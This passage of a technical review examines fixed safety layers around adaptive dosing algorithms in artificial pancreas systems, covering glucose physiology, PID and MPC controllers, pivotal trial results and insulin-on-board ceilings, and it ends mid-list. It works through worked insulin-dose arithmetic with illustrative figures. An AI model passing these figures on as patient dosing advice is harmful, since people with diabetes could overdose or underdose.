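# Hard-coded safety layers around adaptive controllers in artificial pancreas systems

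## How an artificial pancreas works and what can go wrong

An artificial pancreas, also called an automated insulin delivery or closed-loop system, is a medical device that doses insulin automatically, mainly for people with type 1 diabetes. It combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and an algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to adjust the pump every few minutes. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidelines name it "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' trade report *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*. But Leonard, Kamboj and Ebekozien (2026), in *Standards of Care to Practice*, put the share of patients on recommended delivery technology below 30%.

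Many of the dosing algorithms adapt, changing some of their own parameters as data on the patient accumulate. Engineers put a safety layer around the algorithm. This layer is fixed logic, separate from the dosing calculation, that can reduce, block or replace the calculated dose. Some researchers would like to use the same arrangement to contain a learned policy, which is a dosing rule produced by training (a neural network, for instance) rather than written by an engineer. The artificial pancreas, with its sensor, algorithm, fixed rules, pump and user, is a good place to look for evidence on whether that would work, because its safety layers have already been through years of trials, home use and recalls.

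### Insulin with and without a pancreas

In a healthy body, the beta cells of the pancreas release insulin when blood glucose rises, and the insulin lets glucose pass from the blood into tissue. When glucose falls, neighboring alpha cells release the hormone glucagon, which makes the liver turn its stores back into glucose. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells. The disease was fatal until the discovery of insulin in the early 1920s (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, 2016).

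Patients replace the missing insulin with a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, which the body needs even when fasting, and with boluses, which are single larger doses for a meal or a high glucose reading. People on injections usually take long-acting insulin for the basal supply and rapid-acting insulin for boluses. A pump uses only rapid-acting insulin for both, delivered through a thin tube (the cannula) under the skin, so the body has no long-acting reserve if the flow stops.

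Bequette and colleagues give 1 unit of insulin per hour as a typical basal rate, or about 0.08 units every five minutes. They give 15 units as the dose for a large meal, some 180 times the five-minute basal amount. An algorithm that had to infer the meal from rising glucose would be late in starting such a large correction, so commercial systems still rely on the user to announce meals or dose for them. Systems that do this are called hybrid closed loops. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, lists six approved systems in clinical use, all of them hybrids. Even the iLet, which doesn't require users to count carbohydrates, needs a meal announcement.

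### One cycle, from reading to dose

The sensor is a needle-like electrode that sits just beneath the skin in the interstitial fluid, the fluid between cells. An enzyme on the electrode oxidizes glucose, the reaction changes an electric current, and software converts the current into an estimate of blood glucose. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) reports that sensors take a reading every one to five minutes, and that the newest sensors of that time had a mean error of around 9–11%.

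Suppose a reading of 160 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood) arrives, up from 150 five minutes earlier. The software checks that the reading is plausible, since a jump faster than the body can produce suggests a faulty sensor. It updates its estimate of insulin on board, the insulin already delivered that has not yet acted. The algorithm then calculates a dose from these numbers and the patient's settings. One family of algorithms uses the gap between glucose and its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast glucose is changing. Another uses a mathematical model of the patient to predict the effects of different doses and picks the dose with the best predicted result. If the result is 0.15 units, nearly twice the usual basal dose for five minutes, the safety layer compares it with its limits and approves, reduces or cancels it. The pump's motor then pushes any permitted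 amount through the cannula.

Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, say the pump should confirm how many units it actually delivered, because the next estimate of insulin on board depends on that number. If no confirmation arrives, the system has to query the pump, and if communication stays unreliable, closed-loop control has to stop. Otherwise the cycle repeats every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

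### Why the control problem is hard

Controlling glucose is difficult partly because insulin works slowly, though Bequette and colleagues note that the problem can at first look simple to a control engineer, with one quantity to measure and one to adjust. Even rapid-acting insulin delivered under the skin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect by their figure, or roughly 90 by that of Blauw and colleagues, who add that some action may persist for up to eight hours. A dose given at noon is therefore still lowering glucose in the middle of the afternoon, in circumstances that were unknown when it was given.

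A pump can withhold future insulin but cannot remove what it has delivered, and an insulin-only system has no means of actively raising glucose. Suspending delivery also compensates slowly for an overdose. At a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, the pump must stop completely for three hours to offset an excess of 3 units. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, a pooled analysis of home trials, describes two adults who had severe hypoglycemia even though the algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. The wireless link to the pump then failed, an hour before the episodes. The investigators thought that a physically active day had made one episode worse, and that the other patient had probably received extra insulin by mistake while changing the infusion set (the tubing and cannula).

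Sensor readings lag behind blood glucose because glucose takes time to pass from the blood into the interstitial fluid. *Time Lag of Glucose From Intravascular to Interstitial Compartment in Humans* (Basu, Dube and colleagues, 2013) reports a lag of 5–6 minutes in eight healthy adults, measured by injecting labeled glucose into their veins and sampling the fluid under the skin of the abdomen. Sinha (2017) cites 7–8 minutes for fasting people with type 1 diabetes. Basu and colleagues concluded that a lag this short should not be an obstacle to closed-loop control overnight or during fasting. That seems fair, but their volunteers were resting on an empty stomach, and the lag matters most when glucose is changing. Bequette and colleagues estimate that filtering and other processing can add another 5–10 minutes. If glucose falls by 2 mg/dL a minute during exercise, a total lag of 15 minutes makes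 the reading 30 mg/dL too high, so the screen shows 90 mg/dL when blood glucose is 60.

A patient's insulin needs can also range from a third of the planned amount to three times that amount, even without illness, according to Thabit and Hovorka. Two meals with the same carbohydrate content can act at different speeds. Aerobic exercise lowers glucose quickly, while a burst of anaerobic exercise can raise it. If the patient sleeps on the sensor, pressure lasting ten minutes or more lowers its readings, so the algorithm may cut insulin unnecessarily. When the patient rolls over, the readings rise so steeply that the algorithm may respond as if to a meal.

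Illness, hormonal changes and high-fat meals can raise the need for insulin above the amount that built-in safety limits let the algorithm give, according to *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*. Users then add correction doses by hand and risk taking too much.

### Two dangers at different speeds

Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose. It counts as severe when the person needs someone else's help to recover, and it can lead to seizures, coma or death. An insulin overdose can cause severe hypoglycemia within a few hours.

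Too little insulin causes harm more slowly than too much. The body breaks down fat in place of the glucose it can no longer use, which produces acids called ketones. If ketones build up, they cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which *Declining Frequency of Acute Complications Associated with Tubeless Insulin Pump Use* defines as a blood pH below 7.3 or a bicarbonate concentration below 15 mmol/L. Ketoacidosis kills more than 90% of patients if untreated and under 2% with modern care, according to *Effect of Insulin Pump Use on Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Type 1 Diabetes*.

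There is reasonably good data on how quickly glucose and ketones rise after an insulin pump stops. In *Time to Moderate and Severe Hyperglycemia and Ketonemia Following an Insulin Pump Occlusion*, Klonoff, Ayers and colleagues (2024) pooled eight studies in which researchers had deliberately interrupted pump insulin. After the first hour, glucose rose by about 37 mg/dL per hour. On average, it took 5.8 hours for glucose to reach 300 mg/dL, 8.0 hours for ketones to reach a moderately raised level (1.6 mmol/L) and 14.2 hours for them to reach a severe one (3.0 mmol/L). In the same team's simulation of 100 virtual adults, those with the largest glucose rises reached 300 mg/dL in under five hours, while those with the smallest took over nine.

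High glucose is also an unreliable sign of missing insulin. In *Early detection of insulin deprivation in continuous subcutaneous insulin infusion-treated patients* (2006), eight patients went without pump insulin for four hours after an overnight fast. Their mean glucose rose from 150 to 225 mg/dL, a level that an ordinary meal can produce, while their ketones rose from 0.1 to 0.9 mmol/L. An artificial pancreas that measures only glucose can't detect the rise in ketones, which was the faster of the two.

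Stopping the pump is therefore safe only for a limited time, and clinical advice is cautious about how long. Boston Children's Hospital's *Sick day Guidelines* (2025) call for a ketone check once basal delivery has stopped for more than an hour, and Alberta Health Services warns that a patient quickly becomes short of insulin after two hours off the pump. T1D Exchange's *Ketone Management with AID* (2025) lists prolonged suspension, whether by the algorithm or the user, among the causes of ketones in closed-loop users. Unlike the designers of many other machines, the designer of an artificial pancreas cannot treat "off" as safe indefinitely, so any rule that stops insulin needs a rule for starting it again.

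Closed-loop systems may shift risk from severe hypoglycemia toward ketoacidosis. *Comparison of Hybrid Closed Loop and Open Loop Systems*, from the German Center for Diabetes Research (DZD), describes a cohort study of nearly 14,000 young people. Hybrid closed-loop users had fewer hypoglycemic comas but more ketoacidosis, especially if their long-term glucose was high. In *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis of trials, seven of the eight ketoacidosis cases occurred in the automated arms. However, eight cases are very few, and the cohort study was not randomized. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, found no consistent excess of ketoacidosis in the automated arms. Investigators in the trials it covers attributed cases to failed infusion sets or to the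 device not being used as directed, never to the algorithm. A shift in risk is therefore plausible, but its size and cause are uncertain.

### How trials keep score

The main result in most trials is time in range, the share of time that sensor glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Time in range* sets out the international targets, which are more than 70% of the time in that range (at least 17 hours a day), less than 4% below 70 mg/dL (under an hour) and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL (under 15 minutes), the level at which a low becomes serious. In most closed-loop trials, the same kind of sensor guides the dosing and measures the result. Sensors are less accurate during hypoglycemia, as Blauw and colleagues note, so the figure for time below 54 mg/dL is based on the least reliable readings.

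An older, independent check is HbA1c, a blood test for the share of hemoglobin with glucose attached. It reflects average glucose over about three months. The usual goal is below 7%, which corresponds to a time in range of about 70%, according to *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. Because HbA1c reflects an average, a patient who alternates between highs and lows can have the same result as one whose glucose stays level.

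Neither measure counts cases of severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Researchers report these as events per 100 patient-years, that is, per 100 people followed for a year. This rate is nearly useless in small trials. In the 12-week trial *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, one case of ketoacidosis among 46 closed-loop users gave a rate of 8.7. One case also occurred in the extension phase of *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a much longer study of the Omnipod 5 system, but the rate was 0.24.

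Larger numbers come from routine use. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets in a Hybrid Closed-Loop System* covers more than 500,000 days with CamAPS FX, a hybrid system built on a Cambridge algorithm. It includes 11 severe lows and 13 cases of ketoacidosis, or a little under 1 of each per 100 patient-years if users and clinics reported every event, which they may not have. A trial of a few months can measure time in range quite well but can hardly measure the rare harms that a safety layer is meant to prevent.

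### The stack

The system handles each dose in a fixed order. The sensor estimates glucose, the dosing algorithm uses the estimate to propose a dose, the safety layer approves or changes the proposal, and the pump delivers the resulting dose. The user has access to every part of the system.

The safety layer is not fully independent of the control algorithm. Both generally use the same sensor readings and record of past insulin, so an error in either source can mislead both. The two are also not always clearly separate. Blauw and colleagues describe a top layer that examines every insulin request and blocks or reduces unsafe ones. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, instead use an outer loop that raises the glucose target when too much insulin is on board, so that the controller itself calculates a smaller dose.

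The pump sits below the safety layer and can fail undetected. Modern pumps monitor the pressure in the line, but according to Bequette and colleagues, many infusion-set faults never trigger the pressure alarm. The user announces meals, orders boluses, changes the infusion set, answers alarms and can switch the automation off. In an insulin-only system, the user is also the only part of the stack that can raise glucose, by eating.

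Much of the serious harm in the CamAPS FX data stemmed from the pump or the user. Seven of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow oversized manual boluses. Of the 13 ketoacidosis cases, six happened while the closed loop was not running, and four involved a failed infusion set. A limit on the algorithm's output cannot prevent an oversized manual bolus or a loose cannula.

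## Dosing algorithms that adapt, and their trial results

Most commercial systems calculate doses with either proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or model predictive control (MPC). Medtronic's MiniMed pumps use PID, while Insulet's Omnipod 5 and the Cambridge algorithm in CamAPS FX use MPC. Fuzzy logic, which imitates the rules experienced diabetes clinicians follow, is less common, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* reports that manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms proprietary. Outsiders must infer them from regulators' summaries and clinicians' reviews, which sometimes disagree.

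### Two ways to calculate a dose

A PID controller adds up three terms. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, a study that tests a learned policy against PID, gives a formula that comes to this in words:

dose = Kp × (glucose − target) + Ki × (sum of all such gaps so far) + Kd × (change since the last reading)

The three K's are gains, fixed weights that set how much each term counts. (The paper prints the change as an absolute value, which would raise the dose when glucose falls. The standard form keeps the sign.)

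In the earlier example, glucose reads 160 mg/dL, up from 150, and the target is 120. With invented gains, the proportional term is 0.001 × 40, or 0.04 units. If the gaps so far add up to 800, the integral term is 0.0001 × 800, or 0.08 units. The derivative term is 0.003 × 10, or 0.03 units, and the total is 0.15 units. Once glucose settles at 120, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero and the integral term alone supplies the basal insulin. But after a missed meal bolus, hours of high readings make the integral term large, which can keep the dose high while glucose is already falling.

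Insulin feedback reduces this problem by imitating the way insulin in the blood slows further insulin release from a healthy pancreas. In the same study, the algorithm multiplies the PID dose by 1.5 and subtracts half the estimated insulin in the blood. If the PID dose and the estimate are both 0.15 units, the dose stays at 0.15. If the PID dose is the same but the estimate is 0.45 units, the dose falls to zero.

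MPC works from a model of how glucose responds to insulin and food. The model can describe the body's physiology or can be a "black box" fitted to past data, according to *From algorithm to alarm*. In each cycle the controller does the following:

1. It estimates the patient's present state from recent readings and doses.
2. It predicts glucose under many possible series of future doses.
3. It scores each series, for instance by adding the squared gaps between predicted glucose and the target to a penalty for straying from the basal rate, and selects the series with the lowest score.
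4. It delivers only the first dose of that series, discards the rest and starts again at the next reading.

Omnipod 5 predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead, according to *Closed-loop therapy*. The algorithm plans twelve doses, one every five minutes, but the pump delivers only the first before a new reading can correct the plan. Insulin takes 75 to 90 minutes to reach its peak effect, so a score based on the next hour misses much of what a dose will do. The penalty for straying from the basal rate can partly compensate for this.

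Caution can also be built into the score that the controller optimizes. Bequette and colleagues built an MPC algorithm that penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose and accounts for the uncertainty in its predictions. At every step it limits insulin to keep the probability of hypoglycemia low, so it does some of the safety layer's work before the dose reaches that layer.

Researchers have argued for years about whether PID or MPC is better. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that most came to prefer MPC because it can anticipate changes in glucose and is easier to personalize, whereas PID reacts only after glucose has moved. In a trial by Pinsker and colleagues that compared the two, MPC did better and kept glucose in range for nearly 75% of the time, even with an unannounced meal. But Steil, who developed the PID approach, objected that the result applied only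 to the version of PID tested, according to *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*.

Pooled trials don't settle the matter either. In *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, a 2022 meta-analysis, MPC systems raised time in range by 12.6 percentage points over conventional therapy (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 15.5), and PID systems raised it by 9.6 points (−3.7 to 22.9). The PID interval includes zero, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value below 0.00001 printed beside it.

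### What adapts, and how quickly

Omnipod 5 uses a tubeless pump, the Pod, which the user sticks to the skin and replaces every three days. At each change the system recalculates an "adaptive basal rate" from total daily insulin (basal plus bolus). *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a weighted average in which the last four or five Pods count most. A German and Austrian guideline from 2026, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, gives the equivalent period of 12–15 days. But Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024), in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, describe a fading memory of six days.

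On either account, the system adapts slowly compared with many changes in the body. Suppose each new Pod counts for 30% of the average (an invented figure) and an infection raises a patient's insulin use from 40 units a day to 60. The estimate reaches 46 units after one Pod, 50 after two and 57 after five. By then the infection has probably passed and the estimate is too high. The error also affects the maximum dose, because the system can deliver up to four times the adaptive basal rate.

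Medtronic's algorithm starts from total daily insulin and estimates of fasting glucose and of insulin in the blood, according to *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*. The MiniMed 670G was the first commercial hybrid closed loop. Its users must run the pump in manual mode for 48 hours before automation can start, which gives the algorithm a record of their insulin use, according to *MiniMed 670G System*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary republished by Innolitics. The later 780G updates its estimates of daily dose and insulin sensitivity (how far one unit lowers glucose) every 24 hours. It is only for people who need between 8 and 250 units a day, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2023).

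According to *Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia According to Type of Diabetes*, CamAPS HX, a sister app to CamAPS FX, starts from body weight and total daily insulin and sets a new infusion rate every 8 to 12 minutes. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of an earlier version of the Cambridge algorithm. That version identified times of day when a person's insulin needs were consistently higher or lower, and moved its glucose target between 104 and 131 mg/dL, partly based on how accurate its predictions had been.

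Beta Bionics' iLet needs the least information to start, only the user's body weight. It then adjusts basal, correction and meal doses as readings accumulate. Tandem's Control-IQ needs the most information, because it works mainly from the basal rates and other settings that the user and clinic have programmed. It adjusts the dose far more than it adjusts those settings.

Adaptation seems to matter most when the starting settings are poor. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* (Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues, 2021) studied 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. Each spent 20 days on the Cambridge closed loop, without announcing meals, and 20 days on standard insulin therapy, in random order. Time in a slightly narrower range (about 100–180 mg/dL) rose from 36% on the first day of closed loop to over 60% by the end, with no such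 improvement on standard therapy. Total daily insulin did not differ between the first week and the rest, so the gain probably came from better timing.

By contrast, Bally and colleagues saw no clear trend over four weeks in 29 adults with well-controlled type 1 diabetes. The algorithm had copied these participants' programmed basal rates from their pumps. Neither trial tested a version with adaptation switched off, so the comparison is only suggestive.

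All of these algorithms adapt by changing a few named quantities, within limits, in equations that engineers wrote. A reviewer can therefore examine what happens at the lowest and highest value of each. The rule for changing them is also fixed. Medtronic needed a new approval to revise the 780G's "daily user adaptations", which it received in April 2025, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025).

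A neural network policy can have thousands or millions of weights, and typically no single weight represents insulin sensitivity or daily dose. Together, the learned weights determine how the policy turns glucose readings into doses, including for patterns that were rare in training. Limiting any one weight would achieve little, so engineers who want a simple bound have to place it on the output dose.

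Bounded adaptation can't follow fast changes. Bequette and colleagues describe a trial participant who exercised at three in the afternoon on two consecutive days. On the first day, glucose fell so low that the participant needed extra carbohydrates. On the second, with a similar amount of insulin on board, the exercise had almost no effect. A parameter that updates every one to three days can't track that difference.

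### The pivotal trials

A pivotal trial is the main clinical study behind an application for approval. In the single-arm 670G and Omnipod 5 trials, all participants used the new system, and investigators compared the results with participants' own earlier readings. The Control-IQ and iLet trials randomly assigned some participants to a comparison group.

The 670G figures below come from Innolitics, and the Omnipod 5 figures come from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The Control-IQ figures come from Brown and colleagues' *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), and the iLet figures come from the Bionic Pancreas Research Group's *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022).

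| System | Design | People | Time in range | Severe hypoglycemia | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Single-arm, 3.5 months | 123 | 66.7% to 72.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Control-IQ | Randomized, 6 months | 112, against 56 on a pump with a sensor | 61% to 71%, against 59% throughout | 0 in either group | 1, in the closed-loop group |
| Omnipod 5 | Single-arm, 13 weeks | 240 | Children: 52.5% to 68.0%. Adolescents and adults: 64.7% to 73.9% | 3 | 1 |
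| iLet | Randomized, 13 weeks | 219, against 107 on usual care with a sensor | 11 points higher than usual care | 17.7 per 100 patient-years, against 10.8 | 0 in either group |

Single-arm trials may overstate a system's benefit, because participants get extra training and attention and some join after an unusually bad spell. In the Control-IQ trial, the comparison group's time in range stayed at 59% for six months, which suggests that taking part in a trial did little by itself. New hardware doesn't explain much of the Omnipod 5 result either, because over 95% of participants had already used a glucose sensor and about 90% had used a pump.

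The Omnipod 5 improved glucose control differently in each age group. Children spent much less time above 180 mg/dL (30.2%, down from 45.3%) while receiving somewhat more insulin (0.92 units per kilogram a day, up from 0.85). Their median time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, at 1.38% before the trial and 1.48% during it, but among adolescents and adults it fell from 2.00% to 1.09%. Both groups had their best results at night, averaging 78.1% of the time in range between midnight and 6 a.m., which fits the view that meals and activity make glucose harder to control.

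Investigators attributed none of the three severe lows in the Omnipod 5 trial to automated insulin delivery or a malfunction. They suspected that a failed infusion site caused the ketoacidosis case, but still classed the case as possibly related to the device. The FDA's summary also lists 18 cases of prolonged hyperglycemia, defined as glucose of at least 300 mg/dL with raised ketones, and 13 of them were in children. Because the trial had no comparison group, it cannot show whether participants would have had more or fewer cases without the system.

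In the iLet trial, severe hypoglycemia was more frequent among iLet users than in the comparison group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so the trial does not establish whether the iLet raises the risk.

### Newer results, including type 2 diabetes

In a later randomized trial, adults using Omnipod 5 spent 61% of the time in range, against 44% in the control group, according to *Closed-loop therapy*. The same review also reports on a year of routine use by almost 70,000 people. Median time in range was 61% for users aged 2 to 17 and 66% for adults, about 7 or 8 percentage points below the averages in the pivotal trial. Trial participants are probably more motivated and better supported than typical users.

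The 780G was approved for use with two faster-acting insulins in December 2025, based on single-arm studies of 223 and 244 people. Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System* reports time in range of about 77% for adults in both studies, and 66% and 69% for children.

In type 2 diabetes the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly, and many patients eventually need insulin injections. The best evidence in this group comes from *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), in which Kudva and colleagues assigned 319 adults to Control-IQ or to their usual insulin with a glucose sensor for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with Control-IQ and from 51% to 52% without it. One person in the Control-IQ group had severe hypoglycemia.

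The newest pivotal trial tested the twiist system in 307 adults with type 2 diabetes, without a comparison group. Their time in range rose from 57% to 73% over 13 weeks, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. Bellini notes that three other systems already have clearance for type 2.

Some of the benefit in type 2 diabetes may not depend on minute-by-minute automation. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized trial in 30 people who took one insulin injection a day. In one group, an algorithm read sensor data and recommended a dose change once a week. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% in that group and from 50.2% to 55.3% among people who monitored themselves. The trial was small, but the 21-point improvement suggests that finding the right daily dose can matter a great deal.

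### Why these trials cannot credit the safety layer

Together, the trials are strong evidence that closed-loop systems improve average glucose control, but much weaker evidence about rare harms. The 670G trial recorded no severe lows in about 36 patient-years, but the true rate could still be as high as 8 per 100 patient-years. The Omnipod 5 trial recorded three severe lows in 60 patient-years, a rate of 5 per 100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15.

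If a safety layer halved the rate of severe hypoglycemia from 2 to 1 per 100 patient-years, a trial would need about 2,350 patient-years in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. That is about 9,400 people per group for 13 weeks. When the FDA cleared Omnipod 5, it wrote that the study "was not adequately powered to assess differences in the rates of safety events" and said it would order a further study after the launch.

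Even a very large trial of this kind would not show which part of the system prevented harm. Bally and colleagues' trial illustrates this, because they describe the safety rules separately from the adaptive algorithm. The rules capped the infusion rate and stopped insulin when sensor glucose was at or below 77 mg/dL or falling rapidly. Participants spent 76.2% of the time in range with the closed loop and 65.6% with their usual pump therapy. Time below 63 mg/dL fell by 65%, and time below 50 mg/dL by 76%.

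The algorithm may have achieved this by reducing insulin early, before any rule applied. Much of the effect may instead have come from the suspend rule, or from the participants' own actions, since they were told to keep a low-glucose alarm audible during the closed-loop period. In the comparison period, the investigators hid the study sensor's readings, and only 11 of the 29 participants had their own sensor as part of usual care.

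Running the same algorithm with and without its safety rules could separate these explanations, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow that at home. Trials of suspend rules on ordinary pumps come closest. The Pinsker trial compared two dosing algorithms, so it provides little evidence about the safety layer around them. Comparing successive products doesn't isolate that layer's effect either, because dosing features and safeguards can change together. When Medtronic moved from the 770G to the 780G, it added automatic correction boluses and adjustable targets, and it also adjusted the safeguards so that the system would drop out of automatic mode less often.

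A log of every dose that the safety layer changed would be easier evidence to collect. FDA's summary for Omnipod 5 reports that participants spent about 95% of their time in automated mode, but not how often a limit cut a dose. For some hazards, such a log would have been empty. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) calls insulin over-delivery through a malfunction of the 670G a "theoretical risk" because it never happened in the pivotal study or its continuation. Neither therefore tested the alarms and suspensions meant to limit the damage in a real case.

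A low rate of harm could mean that the safety layer stopped many dangerous doses or that the algorithm hardly ever proposed one. Which explanation is correct may not matter much for an approved product, since patients get the algorithm and the layer together, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to keep the layer and replace the algorithm with a learned policy. If the existing algorithms rarely propose a dangerous dose, the trials have barely tested the layer, and a policy with less predictable errors would be its first serious test.

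## Limits on how much insulin the algorithm may give

A limit on each dose offers little protection, because insulin accumulates. Under Omnipod 5's limit of four times the adaptive basal rate, a user whose rate is 1 unit per hour gets at most 0.33 units in any five minutes. One such dose could hardly do harm, but two hours of them would deliver 6 units more than the normal basal supply. If each unit lowers the user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin could lower it by 300 mg/dL. Many designs therefore limit insulin on board, which counts earlier doses as well as the next one.

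### Estimating insulin on board

No sensor measures insulin on board. The software calculates it from the record of past doses and an assumption about how quickly insulin acts. The simplest assumption is a straight line:

insulin on board = dose × (1 − time since dose ÷ duration of insulin action)

With a duration of four hours, 3 units of a 4-unit dose are still active after one hour, 2 after two hours and none after four. The software repeats the calculation for every recent dose and adds the results.

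The body uses insulin along a curve, slowly at first and with a long tail. Bertachi and colleagues model this with two compartments. Insulin enters the first, moves to the second at a rate K and leaves the second at the same rate, and insulin on board is the total in both. For a single dose, their equations reduce to:

insulin on board = dose × (1 + Kt) × e^(−Kt)

Here t is the time in minutes, and their K is 0.013 per minute. With this value, a dose of 4 units leaves 3.3 units after one hour, 2.2 after two and 0.7 after four. The straight line has reached zero by four hours.

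A limit based on active insulin depends on how long the software assumes insulin acts. According to *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (2022), pumps work with settings from 2 to 8 hours, and many patients and clinicians enter a time that is too short. If insulin acts for four hours but the setting is two, then two hours after a 4-unit dose the software counts no active insulin when 2 units remain, so the algorithm can give 2 units too many. Even a well-chosen setting is only an average, because absorption varies by 10–30% within one person.

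### The ceiling, and when it withholds needed insulin

The rule itself is short:

insulin on board + proposed dose ≤ ceiling

One common ceiling on insulin on board is the amount needed to bring glucose from its current reading down to the target. Suppose a user took 4 units an hour ago, so that 3 remain by the straight-line estimate. Glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the correction factor (how far one unit lowers glucose) is 50 mg/dL. Lowering glucose by 110 mg/dL takes 110 ÷ 50, or 2.2 units. The user already has 3 on board, so the rule allows no more. Without the rule, the algorithm might give another 2.2 units, and the resulting 5.2 units could lower glucose by 260 mg/dL, which is more than the current reading.

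The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer if the user undercounted a meal. Suppose glucose was on target an hour ago, and the 4 units were for a meal that the user estimated at 40 grams of carbohydrate, at 1 unit per 10 grams. The meal actually contained 80 grams and needed 8 units, so the user is 4 units short. The 3 units on board are needed to cover food that the gut is still absorbing, but the rule still compares them with a need of 2.2 units and blocks the dose.

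The block is temporary. If glucose reaches 270 mg/dL an hour later, the correction dose is 3.2 units. Only 2 units of insulin remain on board, so the algorithm may give the other 1.2. But insulin acts slowly, so an hour's delay after a large meal can keep glucose high for several hours.

A ceiling based on the glucose reading also rises when the reading is falsely high. If a faulty sensor shows 320 mg/dL instead of 220, the apparent need in the first example becomes 4.2 units, and the rule allows a dose of 1.2 units. A ceiling fixed in advance at 3 units would still block the dose, because it depends only on the insulin record. This is probably the best argument for a fixed ceiling, since most of the more elaborate designs rely on the sensor to some extent.

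### A module that can only reduce the dose

Patek and colleagues (2012), in *Modular Closed-Loop Control of Diabetes*, divided the system into three layers. The lowest communicates with the sensor and pump, the highest recommends doses, and a Safety Supervision Module in the middle is meant to prevent hypoglycemia. They also intended the division to let regulators approve the safety module first and engineers add dosing algorithms later.

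Del Favero, Magni and colleagues (2014), in *From In- to Out-patient Artificial Pancreas Studies*, describe the version that went into human trials. In each cycle, the module does the following:

1. It estimates the patient's metabolic state from sensor readings and past insulin, using a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine a model's predictions with noisy measurements.
2. It predicts the risk of hypoglycemia 30 to 45 minutes ahead.
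3. It cuts the requested dose according to that risk, with a strength that depends on details such as the patient's weight and basal rate.

One version of this brake multiplies the programmed insulin rate by 1 ÷ (1 + kR), where R is a risk score and k depends on the patient's insulin sensitivity. If k is 1, a risk score of 0 leaves the rate unchanged, a score of 1 halves it and a score of 9 cuts it to a tenth, whereas predictive suspension stops delivery completely. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so the module cannot add insulin, whatever algorithm it is used with. A shield around a learned policy can work in much the same way.

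However, the module can still let too much insulin through. If the sensor reads falsely high, the predicted risk of hypoglycemia is low, and the module passes a dangerous dose without reducing it. When cutting insulin won't be enough to prevent hypoglycemia, the trial system shows a red light, and the user has to eat.

In Patek and colleagues' simulations, the module reduced hypoglycemia under "non-ideal operating conditions". Del Favero and colleagues also summarize two hospital studies in which participants spent 22 hours on a closed loop and 22 hours on their usual therapy, in random order. In one, 15 adults used the safety module with a deliberately cautious controller. When it predicted high glucose, the controller calculated the correction bolus needed to bring glucose down to 150 mg/dL and gave half of it, at most once an hour. For a predicted 250 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50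 mg/dL per unit, it would calculate 2 units and deliver 1. Time in range rose and hypoglycemia fell, both significantly.

In the other study, 12 people used the same module with a model predictive controller, and their time in range also rose without a significant increase in hypoglycemia. The comparison of hypoglycemia between the two controllers was inconclusive, so these studies don't show whether the module made the more aggressive controller as safe as the cautious one.

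The same group later ran a randomized trial in which 18 adults used the system for 40 hours while staying at a hotel and eating in restaurants. Thabit and Hovorka give its main result as a median low blood glucose index (a score for the risk of lows) of 0.64, compared with 1.12 for an ordinary pump and sensor. That is encouraging, but like the pivotal trials, this one tested the whole system, so only the simulations test the module by itself.

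### Raising the target instead of cutting the dose

Revert Tomás, Garelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safety auxiliary feedback element for the artificial pancreas in type 1 diabetes*, proposed the SAFE layer. It enforces a ceiling on insulin on board by changing the glucose target that the controller aims for. Bertachi and colleagues set out the steps:

1. The layer estimates insulin on board with the two-compartment model.
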